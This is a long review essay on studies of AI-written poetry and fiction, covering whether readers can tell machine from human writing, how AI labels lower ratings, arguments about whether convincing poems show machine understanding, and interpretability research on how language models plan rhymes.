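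There are several reasons not to conclude from this that machines write better than novelists. The human writers were paid $75 a passage to imitate someone else's style, which isn't what they trained for. The fine-tuned models supplied only 30 passages, one for each author, and nobody had to write a passage longer than 450 words. The models had also been trained on each author's complete works, while the writers had twenty excerpts and whatever they already knew. The result is still striking. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports from interviews that the trained writers had an "identity crisis" when they learned they had preferred the AI's passages, and that some began to question their own judgment of good writing.

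### What changed in 2026

Some newer studies suggest that an education in literature does little to help readers tell machine poems from human ones. For *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew free verse. In each session they introduced a principle, criticized the model's drafts and asked for revisions, as in a poetry workshop. The model, which took the pen name Naomi Efron, never learned to rhyme consistently in Hebrew. Fifty humanities students and graduates then each judged three of its poems and three by established poets. They identified 54% of the human poems and 52% of the machine's poems as human.

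With 150 judgments of each kind, that two-point difference is very uncertain. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 18 points in the readers' favor to 14 points against them, so the readers may have had modest skill that the test was too small to detect. Tohar and colleagues also chose the machine's 18 test poems from 30, partly to avoid near-duplicates. That is reasonable for a questionnaire, but it hides repetition that might have helped readers recognize the machine's poems.

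Two smaller tests used readers with more specific knowledge. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry correctly identified about 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones, so they too were more likely to call a poem human if a machine had written it. The paper emphasizes 30 AI poems that nobody identified, but if two people judged each poem, as the design suggests, random guessing would also have produced about 30. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four people with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese literature judged 600 poems each, and they couldn't reliably tell AI poems from human ones either.

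In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues showed 144 students at Japanese universities haiku by six models, mixed with human ones from online contests. The students identified authorship correctly about half the time with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and between 59% and 67% of the time with three smaller models. They also did no better than chance with StableLM-7B, a small model trained for Japanese, so the results don't clearly show that better models are harder to spot. Haiku may be too short to contain many signs of machine writing, and the researchers had already excluded any that broke the syllable pattern or lacked a season word.

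The students also rated the haiku, and their ratings match Porter and Machery's main finding, this time in another language and with newer models. Students were more likely to say that a person had written a haiku when they thought it was fluent, coherent and poetic, but they were no more likely to be right.

These readers seem to have done worse than the MFA writers, but they had to identify the author of a short poem, while the writers only had to choose the better of two prose passages. Nobody in these studies asked working poets to compare pairs of poems by an ordinary chat model and a person, which would be the closest match to the prose experiment.

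The largest comparison was a New York Times quiz in March 2026 that asked readers to choose between human and AI passages without saying which was which. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI's writing, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The newspaper had asked an AI to pick a strong piece of existing writing and then write its own version. In *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blogger who chose the human passage three times out of five complained that the AI had selected the passages it was compared with, and that some of them weren't especially good. FlowingData (2026) noted that short passages don't need to stay coherent for long, and expected human writers to do better in longer pieces.

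Whole short stories are a somewhat harder test. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes experiments at Villanova University in which people struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher until they learned who had written them.

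## How does believing that a machine wrote a text change a reader's opinion of it?

Readers tend to rate a story a little lower when they believe an AI wrote it. Researchers usually test this by telling people who wrote a text, sometimes falsely, and comparing the ratings. Outside experiments, texts often have no label or an unreliable one, so readers guess who wrote them. Whether liking a text makes readers think a person wrote it is a separate question.

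The Villanova experiments dealt with both labels and guesses. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg published them in 2026 as *Bot or not* in *Judgment and Decision Making*. This was the "new study" that Marketplace discussed on 2 December 2026, so the broadcast adds no evidence to the newspaper stories of that August.

### Six stories under true and false labels

*La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, an article in the Spanish marketing magazine Reason Why, describes Sears and Weisberg's first experiment. The participants were 1,682 adults who matched the American population in age, gender and race. Each read one of six stories of about 1,000 words. Three were by people and had appeared in literary magazines or collections, and ChatGPT 4.0 wrote the other three on similar themes. Sears and Weisberg told some readers truthfully whether a person or AI had written their story and misled others.

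Readers rated how absorbing their story was on a scale from −3 to 3. ChatGPT's stories averaged 1.42 and the human ones 1.00. When *Reason Why* sorts the same ratings by label, stories labeled as human-written averaged 1.32 and those labeled as AI-written averaged 1.10. The 0.22-point difference is the AI penalty, the drop in a reader's rating when a text carries an AI label.

In this experiment, the actual author made about twice as much difference as the label. If the two effects simply add up, and the groups were of equal size, the four averages would be roughly these:

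| | Readers told a person wrote it | Readers told an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Story by ChatGPT | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| Story by a person | 1.11 | 0.89 |

The top left figure is consistent with a statement from the journal's publisher, quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), that readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories labeled as human-written. The table also suggests that readers would have rated ChatGPT's stories higher even if every story had been labeled correctly, because the penalty for the AI label was smaller than their lead.

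Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports the lead as 8% for engagement and 6% for quality. The 8% appears to come from shifting the ratings to a 1-to-7 scale, which turns 1.42 and 1.00 into 5.42 and 5.00. Dividing the original ratings would have given a lead of 42%, so percentages like these mean little without the scale.

The Villanova study gives stronger evidence about labels than about actual authorship. Readers saw the same stories under both labels, so differences between the stories can't explain the penalty. But the comparison between ChatGPT and people depends on three stories each, and different stories might have given a different result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues had 100 students and ChatGPT write a total of 200 stories from similar prompts, then gave 380 people one story each without saying who had written it. These readers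 found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but were less absorbed in ChatGPT's, the opposite of the Villanova result. The analysis attributed the difference to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. The students weren't professional writers either, so the preference for ChatGPT at Villanova may have a lot to do with those six stories or that version of ChatGPT.

### Two hundred words and no clear penalty

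Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, looked for the same penalty and didn't find it. They preregistered their experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before running it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words each, and every participant read one. Some saw the author line "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some saw "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", and the rest saw no author line.

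Participants rated the story from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it. The four ratings together averaged 4.72 when the story was credited to J. Taylor, 4.52 when it was credited to Claude and 4.37 when no author was named. Differences of that size can easily arise by chance in a group of 254. Todasco and Cesare had predicted that the story with no named author would score between the other two, but it scored lowest.

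The 0.20-point difference between J. Taylor and Claude is nearly the same as the 0.22-point difference at Villanova, on a scale of the same width. The studies therefore differ on whether there is a detectable penalty, but their best estimates of its size are similar, although one is for absorption and the other is for an average of four ratings.

The difference in sample size explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Todasco and Cesare had about 80 readers per label, so their results are compatible with anything from a penalty of about 0.6 points for the AI to a bonus of about 0.2. If the true penalty were 0.2 points, their experiment would detect it only about one time in seven. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 800 readers per label, and Sears and Weisberg had about 840. Todasco and Cesare say that their experiment could detect medium effects but not small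 ones, and that their results allow for a small penalty, no penalty, or a slight benefit from naming an author.

Larger bodies of evidence mostly show that readers rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Berg, Raj and Seamans, found this effect for several kinds of creative writing, including writing that a person had supposedly produced with an AI's help. The average drop across all their experiments was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The drop from J. Taylor to Claude was about 4%. Two years earlier, the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) had also reported that readers marked down stories with an AI label, whether or not an AI had written them.

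### Why the penalty varies

Porter and Machery's readers penalized poems much more than either group of story readers penalized stories. All three scales span six points from bottom to top.

| Study | What people rated | Drop with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | Overall quality of ten poems | About 0.8 points |
| Sears and Weisberg, in Reason Why | Absorption in one story of about 1,000 words | 0.22 points |
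| Todasco and Cesare | Average of four ratings of one story of about 200 words | 0.20 points, possibly chance |

Length can't be the main cause. A 200-word story takes about a minute to read, which leaves readers little time to get absorbed in it or to lose interest because of its author. But the Villanova stories were five times as long and the drop was about the same, and most of the poems were short.

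Genre is a more likely explanation, since many people expect a poem to express somebody's feelings and may expect less of that from a light summer story. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found direct evidence that genre matters within fiction. They told some readers that an AI had written the story in front of them. In an experiment with 325 people, this made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction. In a second experiment, with 489 people, it did so again for contemporary fiction but made no difference for science fiction, perhaps because a machine author seems appropriate there. Lincoln Michel similarly suggested that machine-like prose was excusable in the story Sam Altman posted because its narrator was a machine.

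The penalty also depends on what researchers measure. Johnson (2025), in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, found in an experiment that people said they preferred a human's story, yet most spent as much time and money on a story when they believed an AI had written it.

Averages can also hide differences between readers. In the experiment with the summer stories, people who felt more positive about AI were more willing to recommend a story under Claude's name, but this attitude mattered much less for a story under J. Taylor's. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, a person one standard deviation more negative about AI than average would score the AI-labelled story about 1.1 points lower on willingness to recommend. Among people one standard deviation more positive than average, the penalty disappeared. An average penalty near zero could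 therefore come from a sample with many AI enthusiasts, and the same label might lower ratings noticeably among, say, subscribers to a poetry magazine.

Some readers don't take in a label that says who wrote a text. Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 couldn't say afterwards who the supposed author was, although nearly all of them had understood the story. The analysis left them out. A magazine's readers would include such people, so a small disclosure line might have less effect in print than in an experiment.

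### A hundred and forty-eight minutes or six

The labels made a very large difference to how much work people thought had gone into the story. Todasco and Cesare asked how long the author had spent writing and refining it. The typical answer was 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 75 minutes with no author and 6 minutes for Claude. (These are geometric means, a kind of average that a few enormous answers can't dominate. The ordinary mean for J. Taylor was almost 19 hours.)

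People often judge quality partly by apparent effort, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic. Todasco and Cesare found that readers who assumed a story took more time to write also enjoyed it more, even among people who had all seen Claude's name. An AI label may make a story less enjoyable by making it look effortless, but this correlation doesn't establish that.

Todasco and Cesare's results give some reason to doubt that readers enjoy a story less because they assume it took less time to write. For *The Endless Summer*, their analysis implied that the shorter assumed time should have lowered enjoyment of Claude's version by about a point. Yet readers enjoyed it slightly more under Claude's name (4.88) than under J. Taylor's (4.79). For the analysis to hold, the AI label would need some unexplained benefit of about the same size. A simpler explanation is that at least part of the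 effect runs the other way, and people who enjoyed the story assumed that it had taken longer to write. Todasco and Cesare recommend changing the assumed effort directly, for instance by telling different readers that the same AI spent a minute or a week on the text, which would help to show whether assumed effort affects enjoyment.

Berg, Raj and Seamans instead attribute the penalty to a perceived lack of authenticity. In their experiments, people found writing less authentic when they thought an AI had produced it, and this accounted statistically for the lower ratings. The researchers tried several methods that earlier work suggested might reduce the penalty, but it persisted.

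*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that evaluators judged the same features of a text in opposite ways depending on who they were told wrote it. For example, a reader might find a plain sentence restrained if they think a novelist wrote it, but empty if they think a chatbot did. The labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 percentage points in favor of texts labeled as human. They shifted AI models' judgments by 34.3 points, presumably because the models had learned the prejudice from what people write about machines.

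Whether readers are wrong to mark down a text because they believe a machine wrote it depends on what they are judging. Weisberg, as quoted in The Star, thinks people underestimate AI because they assume that creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience, and she calls such public assumptions "increasingly out of date". That is a fair criticism of readers who rate the quality of the same sentences lower when they are credited to a machine. It is weaker against readers who value a connection with the author. A condolence letter means less to the recipient once they learn that a secretary wrote it, but this doesn't mean they misjudged the prose.

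### When readers have to guess

Sears and Weisberg ran two more experiments, with 424 and 481 people, in which participants read stories by ChatGPT and by humans and guessed who had written each. Il Foglio reports that 39% of the guesses were correct in one experiment and 52% in the other. Groups of this size would normally score between about 45% and 55% by guessing at random, so 52% is consistent with chance but 39% is too low. By the same arithmetic as for Porter and Machery's poems, the 39% means that people called ChatGPT's stories human about 22 percentage points more often than they called the human stories human. The other experiment showed no such tendency, so it may well depend on the details of the test.

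People who said they knew a lot about AI were better at recognizing machine-written text, but knowledge of fiction didn't help, according to the abstract of an earlier version of *Bot or not*. That makes sense if the useful clues are patterns common in machine writing, such as stories about lighthouse keepers, which a person can learn without reading many novels.

Porter and Machery explained scores below 50% by proposing that readers take their own enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a human wrote it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed Porter and Machery's data to see how closely readers' liking for a poem was related to their guess about its author. They used the 230 participants who saw no author label and guessed each poem's author after rating it.

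The analysis adjusts for the fact that some readers rate everything generously or call nearly everything human, and that some poems are popular or look human to everyone. After these adjustments, readers who liked a poem more than their own habits and its general reception would predict were also unusually likely to call it human. Each extra point of rated quality on the seven-point scale raised the chance of a "human" judgment by 11.5 percentage points. Someone who gave a poem a 6 would be about 35 percentage points more likely to call it human than if they had given it a 3.

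Readers who rated a poem higher were more likely to call it human, whether it was ChatGPT's or a real poet's. This helped them identify some poems, but it often misled them because they liked ChatGPT's poems better, by about a point. At 11.5 percentage points for each point of quality, that preference would be more than enough to produce the 6.8-point tilt toward calling machine poems human in Porter and Machery's first experiment. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different participants and a pattern among readers of the same poem may not hold across different poems.

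Chen and colleagues found the same link in a much larger dataset about pictures. In 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI image generators, and 11,123 people judged which ones a human had made. Of the 9,152 who judged their own favorite, 76.6% said a human had made it. Other people said this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for differences between people and between pictures, the gap was 22.1 percentage points, and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

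Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, compared with 60% among the most enthusiastic. At least a third of each group, whatever its opinion of AI art, chose an AI picture as their favorite and believed that a person had made it.

### Four explanations and a missing experiment

Neither dataset shows what causes what. Chen and colleagues describe four processes that could link liking a text to believing a human wrote it, and more than one could be involved.

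- The belief could come first. A reader suspects that a person wrote the poem and enjoys it more for that reason, as readers do when a label tells them so. In that case the link should be strongest among people who care most about human authorship.
- The liking could come first. The reader is moved, assumes that only a mind could have moved them, and infers a human author. This should happen even among people with nothing against AI, and some participants did give reasons of this kind in their own words.
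- Something else about the work could cause both. A reader who recognizes a famous poem may like it and know that a person wrote it. But recognition can't explain why the link is just as strong for AI pictures. A sense that somebody meant something by the work could, because a machine's work can give that impression too.
- People may want their answers to agree. Having praised a poem, a participant may feel odd about attributing it to a machine a moment later.

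The poetry readers rated the poems before guessing who wrote them, but they could have formed a suspicion while reading, so the order of the questions doesn't rule out an effect of suspicion on the ratings. In an older experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, 65 people either rated 60 images first or sorted them into human-made and computer-made first, and the order made no difference. All four explanations are consistent with this result.

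Label experiments change what people believe about who wrote a text and then measure how much they like it, so they are good evidence that belief affects liking. To test whether liking also affects belief, a researcher has to change how much people like a text without directly changing their beliefs about its author. Chen and colleagues propose borrowing a method from research on mood. People in a good mood report being more satisfied with their lives, but the effect fades if someone points out the real cause of the mood.

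With poems, the experiment might have everyone read the same unsigned poems while pleasant music plays, after telling half of them that the music may be lifting their mood. If people use their enjoyment as evidence about the author, those told about the music should rely on it less, since the music could explain some of it, and the link between liking a poem and calling it human should weaken. If they merely want to give consistent answers, being told about the music shouldn't matter much. Chen and colleagues add that this information must not itself change how people read or what they believe about the source, which could be hard to ensure.

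Readers probably rate a poem lower when they believe a machine wrote it, and are probably also more likely to believe a machine wrote a poem they dislike, though no one has yet run the experiment to test this. In the poetry data, the rating gap between poems that readers believed were human and poems they believed were AI was about as large as the effect of an explicit label. A hunch should affect a rating less than a plain statement from the researcher does, so belief alone may not explain the whole gap.

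### "Human" as a compliment

Whichever explanation is right, calling a text human is partly a way of rating it. A reader who calls a machine's poem "astoundingly human-like" may have noticed that it resembles what people write, or may just have enjoyed it. Similarly, a reader who says "this sounds like AI" may have noticed features such as repeated names and tidy quatrains, or may just think the writing is bad.

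For ordinary readers, liking a poem was a poor guide to whether a person or a machine wrote it. Ernest Davis's rule for sorting Porter and Machery's poems, based only on stanzas and rhymes, did far better than the participants. Calling a text humanlike is therefore more informative when the reader can point to features of the text that support the description.

Training a chat model on people's ratings makes its answers more pleasing, which could help it "pass as human" with more readers even if the training also made its text less like human writing. Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT's poems, which readers often took for human work even though so many were in quatrains.

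The description "disturbingly humanlike" is harder to explain as a compliment. *Beauty Is Human* measures people's favorite pictures and their ratings of quality, but a poem that repeats "HELP ME" eight times might score low on quality and still convince a reader that it came from a mind. Chen and colleagues describe people inferring a mind because they were moved, and that inference would apply to fright as well as pleasure. Testing this would require asking readers how unsettled they felt by an unsigned poem before asking them who wrote it.

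## Does a convincing poem show that the machine understands anything?

Someone who is moved by a machine's poem and concludes that the machine must have felt something is making an argument, usually without noticing. Written out, it runs:

1. The poem reads as if someone felt it and meant it.
2. People write such poems by feeling and meaning things.
3. So the machine felt and meant something too.

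Calling a poem "humanlike" can lead readers to conclude that the machine understands what it writes. The word describes a likeness between texts, but readers infer that the texts were also produced in similar ways. This argument also treats understanding, meaning and feeling as the same thing, though one can occur without another. A bored student, for example, can understand a poem's rhyme scheme and feel nothing about the poem.

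### From the page to a mind

Many readers sincerely report that a machine's poem reads as if someone felt it, though their reports depend partly on how much they liked it. It is less certain that people write moving things out of feeling, since they also write them on commission, as parody or to fill a page. Joey Connolly's PN Review essay on *I Am Code* opens with a week near Lake Maggiore, where "bats skittered and needled above us" while he learned that most of his fellow writers believed in ghosts. Several pages later he admits that he made the scene up as a pastiche of popular science writing.

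The step from people to machines is weaker still. How far a poem should change anyone's mind about its author depends on how much likelier the poem would be if the author felt something:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such a poem if the author feels) / (chance of such a poem if the author doesn't)

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a bereaved person is ten times as likely as anyone else to write a raw elegy. Such an elegy then raises the odds that its author is bereaved tenfold. A language model trained on many elegies will write one whenever somebody asks, and as far as anyone can tell, it is about equally likely to do so whether or not it feels anything. Its elegy therefore barely changes the odds that it feels something.

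A convincing poem isn't evidence that the machine feels nothing, either. Learning to predict human writing may produce feelings as a by-product. But the reason to believe this would be how the model was trained, so a shopping list by the same model would support it about as well as an elegy.

A poem with twenty correct rhymes in a row is decent evidence that something in the program tracks rhyme, because a program that didn't track sound would hardly ever produce one.

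### Nick Cave and the struggle to write

The Australian songwriter Nick Cave (2023), in *Issue #218* of his newsletter The Red Hand Files, answered a fan who had sent him a ChatGPT song in his style, with a chorus that begins "I am the sinner, I am the saint". Cave had already received dozens of these. He wrote that the song "sucks", but allowed that ChatGPT might one day write one nobody could tell from an original. He thought even that song would be "a kind of burlesque", because songs arise out of suffering and "data doesn't suffer".

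Cave mainly uses "suffering" to mean the struggle of making a song, in which a writer abandons what worked before and runs into his own limits. The fact that comfortable people sometimes write good songs is therefore a weak objection to his view. He argues that listeners recognize their own struggle in the writer's, and that a program that has "endured nothing" has no struggle for them to recognize.

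By April 2026 Cave thought much better of the songs, but his conclusion was the same. In *Issue #359*, Cave (2026) expects machines to produce songs identical in presentation to human ones, "perhaps even superior, but entirely devoid of soul". He also says that listeners perceive, on some level, the battle that the songwriter fought. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the songs sound identical, listeners can't be hearing the battle and must instead know or believe that it took place.

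Cave's view holds on those terms, because people do care how things came about. A marathon time stops being interesting once we learn that the runner took a taxi. But his view doesn't help someone reading an unsigned poem, and it provides no evidence about machines. Cave assumes that algorithms don't feel before he judges the song, though he hedges with "as far as I know".

He did find one line he identified with, about having the fire of hell in his eyes. He wrote that it was true of him, and that the fire was ChatGPT. He was joking, but he had also supplied a speaker for whom the line was true, as readers of machine verse generally do.

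### Ted Chiang and the number of choices

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in The New Yorker in 2024 that AI isn't going to make art, basing his argument on the decisions involved in making it. He restated this argument in an interview, Erickson's *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), where he called art "a concentrated form of intention" and said that generative AI, which is about "small inputs and big outputs", dilutes what the user intended. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), he said that a novelist needs control over every sentence, which a short prompt can't give.

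A rough count supports him. If a poet writing a hundred words chooses each one from ten that would do, the poem takes the equivalent of about 332 yes-or-no decisions. The editors of *I Am Code* printed roughly one poem in 115, which is equivalent to about seven such decisions per printed poem. Picking the best of 10,000 poems would be equivalent to about thirteen.

Longer prompts and rounds of revision add more decisions. Vauhini Vara wrote much of "Ghosts" herself, and the team behind the Hebrew poet Naomi Efron criticized drafts for seven months. Chiang allows for this in principle but expects little from it in practice. He told Erickson that a program useful to artists would have to offer many "degrees of freedom", as Photoshop does. He doesn't object to using a model for ideas, as Philip K. Dick used the I Ching, a Chinese divination text, to plot *The Man in the High Castle*. But in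 Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he says that a writer's medium is sentences and that he can't picture a technology giving anyone greater control over them. He makes a small exception for using language models to write about language models, which he thinks could become a niche. *I Am Code* and the story that Sam Altman posted would both fit that niche.

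The count covers only what the person decided, and leaves out the three hundred or so other decisions that were settled somehow between the prompt and the poem. Chiang compares a model to a kiosk with a librarian hidden behind it, who finds the book closest to a customer's idea and changes the names. The customer plainly isn't the author of the result. But somebody wrote the librarian's book, whereas nobody wrote the particular poem that a model produces. Chiang's comparison can't settle whether the model's word choices deserve to be called decisions, because that depends on what happens inside the model.

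In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, the critic Henry Oliver (2024) agreed that AI was writing bad poetry but disagreed that the technology rules out good art. He found it mysterious that a program so capable at other things was so bad at poetry. His puzzlement seems the better response to the quality of the poems, but better poems wouldn't refute Chiang, just as better songs didn't change Cave's mind.

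Chiang's second argument is about the audience. He asks people who love painting to imagine a machine that produces a profoundly moving image each time they press a button. He thinks nobody could respond with rapture to every image, because knowing that another is always available makes each one disposable. He concludes that the value of art isn't only in the object. The evidence on this is indirect. The AI label lowered ratings only slightly in the Villanova experiment, but those readers saw one story and couldn't generate more. Josh Morgenthau could get new poems more or less on demand, and some still frightened him. Chiang could still be right, since not all of the poems had that effect.

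### Words that nobody meant

The best-known name for the sceptical position comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. On their view, a language model strings word forms together by how they usually combine, not by what they mean. Readers supply the meaning, because they are so used to treating language as somebody's attempt to communicate that they can't easily stop. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Bender and colleagues conclude that if one side of an exchange has no meaning, the other side's sense of having understood it is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language".

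This view explains the older cases very well. ELIZA's users and Racter's readers found meaning in text from programs that certainly did not understand words like "boat" or "lamb". Anyone who thinks the same experience is stronger evidence of understanding when the program is larger needs to explain why.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have even a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those kinds. They accept that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can learn true things from them.

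It is hard to argue that an actual line of a language model's verse is meaningless. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* separates what words mean in a language from what a speaker means by them, and warns against tying the two together too closely. A joke that Connolly tells for another purpose shows the difference. A diner complains, "Waiter, waiter, there's a soup in my fly." The waiter knows what the man means, but the sentence is funny because it also means something he never intended. Similarly, when code-davinci-002 wrote "my creator is dead", the words meant in English that the speaker's creator was dead. As a statement about OpenAI in 2022, the line was false, and a meaningless string of words couldn't be false.

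So a poem can mean something even though nobody meant anything by it. But its meaning does not support the claim that the machine has a mind, because that meaning could come entirely from the English language and the reader. It also does not settle whether anything inside the model keeps track of what the words are about, as the parrot comparison denies. Researchers have investigated that question.

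### The text without its author

Many critics would say that whether the machine understands anything doesn't matter to a poem. Connolly offers one strong definition of poetry as language in which words stop being clues to a speaker's intention and "claim full significance in themselves". If a diner complains of soup in his fly, we assume he misspoke and meant a fly in his soup, but in a poem the words would mean soup in a fly. The French critic Roland Barthes declared the author dead, and Connolly remarks that readers who had really accepted this would react to a machine's poem exactly as they do to a person's.

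van Heerden and Bas (2021), in *AI as Author*, apply this kind of reading to GPT-2. OpenAI had listed fires burning under water among the model's failures. Van Heerden and Bas, one a literary scholar and the other a computer engineer, find the image "rather intriguing" if read figuratively, and argue that a weakness in a factual text can be a strength in a creative one. They worry that developers who reward fluency and coherence will train out the ambiguity that poems live on. They also mention an earlier experiment in which half the judges took lines by Dickinson, Dryden, Tennyson and Shakespeare for a machine's, perhaps because they mistook difficulty for error.

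People already judge a poem by its text alone when the author is unknown. Nobody knows who wrote "Sir Patrick Spens", but the ballad's drowned sailors are still affecting. The risk is that readers will excuse every error as a figure of speech and find fault with nothing. But they can still be strict, for example by asking whether the rest of the poem uses the underwater fire or drops it in the next line. Connolly's complaint about the broken rhythm in "Electronic Flower" didn't depend on who or what wrote the poem.

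Dan Power's *Memory Foam* (2023) is a collection made entirely of ChatGPT's replies. Connolly compares a passage from it, in which the chatbot apologizes, with a similar-sounding one from a prize-winning book by Phoebe Power. He thinks it "idiotic" to infer from the likeness that computers can write poetry as people do, because human poets had spent years working toward that flat, pasted-together style and the chatbot's apology happened to resemble it.

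The text-alone view, which holds that a poem's worth doesn't depend on who wrote it, is the most favorable of these positions to machine poems. But it can't be used to argue that the machine has a mind, because it implies that a poem's worth is not evidence about its author.

### Prediction and averaging

Connolly claims that language models can only produce an average of amateur verse because of what they are trained on. He notes in PN Review that a single website holds four million amateur poems.

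Connolly says ChatGPT needed 300 billion words of training to write prose like a competent teenager, and he assumes it would need as many words of good contemporary poetry to write poetry equally well. At 10,000 words per volume, that comes to his figure of thirty million volumes. He doubts that poets could write even 3,000 volumes with one coherent aim before fashions changed, which leaves the supply short by a factor of 10,000.

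The division is correct, but a teenager who writes a decent poem may have heard English for fifteen years as well as reading thirty books of verse. A model likewise learns grammar from prose, along with most of what it can use in a poem about the moon or a funeral. Sawicki's group needed only 300 poems to bring GPT-3 much closer to Whitman's style.

A language model estimates what comes next in the particular text it is given, so "averaging" is also the wrong word for what it does. A model trained on equal numbers of sonnets and limericks writes one or the other, depending on how the text begins, rather than a poem of intermediate length.

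To use invented figures, suppose that 1% of the poems in the training text are by strange poets and 99% are by conventional ones. After the words "my heart is", the strange poets write "a turnip" 30% of the time and the conventional ones never do. Given only those three words, a model that had learned the proportions perfectly would give "a turnip" a probability of 0.3%. Now suppose the model also sees three earlier lines, each ten times as likely to appear in a strange poet's work as in a conventional poet's. The odds that the poem is by a strange poet rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, or about 91%, and the probability of "a turnip" rises to 27%. The training text is the same, but the earlier lines have changed which part of it is relevant.

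A weaker version of Connolly's claim is true. With little context, a model falls back on what is common, and a low temperature or training on people's ratings strengthens this tendency. Connolly asked Google's chatbot Bard for a poem in the manner of Anne Carson, John Ashbery and Jorie Graham and got "A field of light, a field of sound" and seven similar lines. It's fair to call that conventional, but one chat model's response to a list of names can't show what every language model must always do.

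The turnip example only reproduces a style that was already in the training text, so it does not show whether models can go beyond what people have written. In 2026, AI systems found proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is relevant to whether they can be original but not to whether they feel anything.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

The best evidence about what happens inside a model when it writes verse comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

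A model could write a rhyming line by improvising most of it and then looking for a word that rhymes, or it could choose the ending first and write toward it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce much of that activity using 30 million "features". Each feature tends to be active for one recognizable thing, such as a particular word or the sound of a rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line.

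A feature can be active without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers tested the "rabbit" feature by suppressing it at the line break. The model then wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a "green" feature taken from another poem, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but did not rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other point in the text. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the ending. The feature had helped to produce "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit. With the feature suppressed, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

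The team then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the green version continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". Although this isn't the exact word, it suggests that the feature represents something about the animal as well as the spelling.

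The researchers acknowledge that they selected these examples. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan. Across all their tasks, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most publishers of machine verse have been far less open about how they chose what to publish.

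### Do other models plan?

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers turned to models that anyone can download. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 of them. They averaged a model's internal activity over lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added one and a half times the difference between the two averages to the model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. One model had followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it toward rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

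The researchers also tested whether the middle of a line already points to its ending. They removed the first line and the final rhyme word, then had each model supply the missing final word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, much as a person shown only "bathed in a golden" might guess "light".

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), the latter also a main contributor to the Claude study, ran a harder test and found weaker evidence of planning. When they interfered with the larger Qwen-3 models they tested at the end of the first line, the models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so those models do prepare a rhyme in advance. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original line had. These models mostly began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first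 line near the end.

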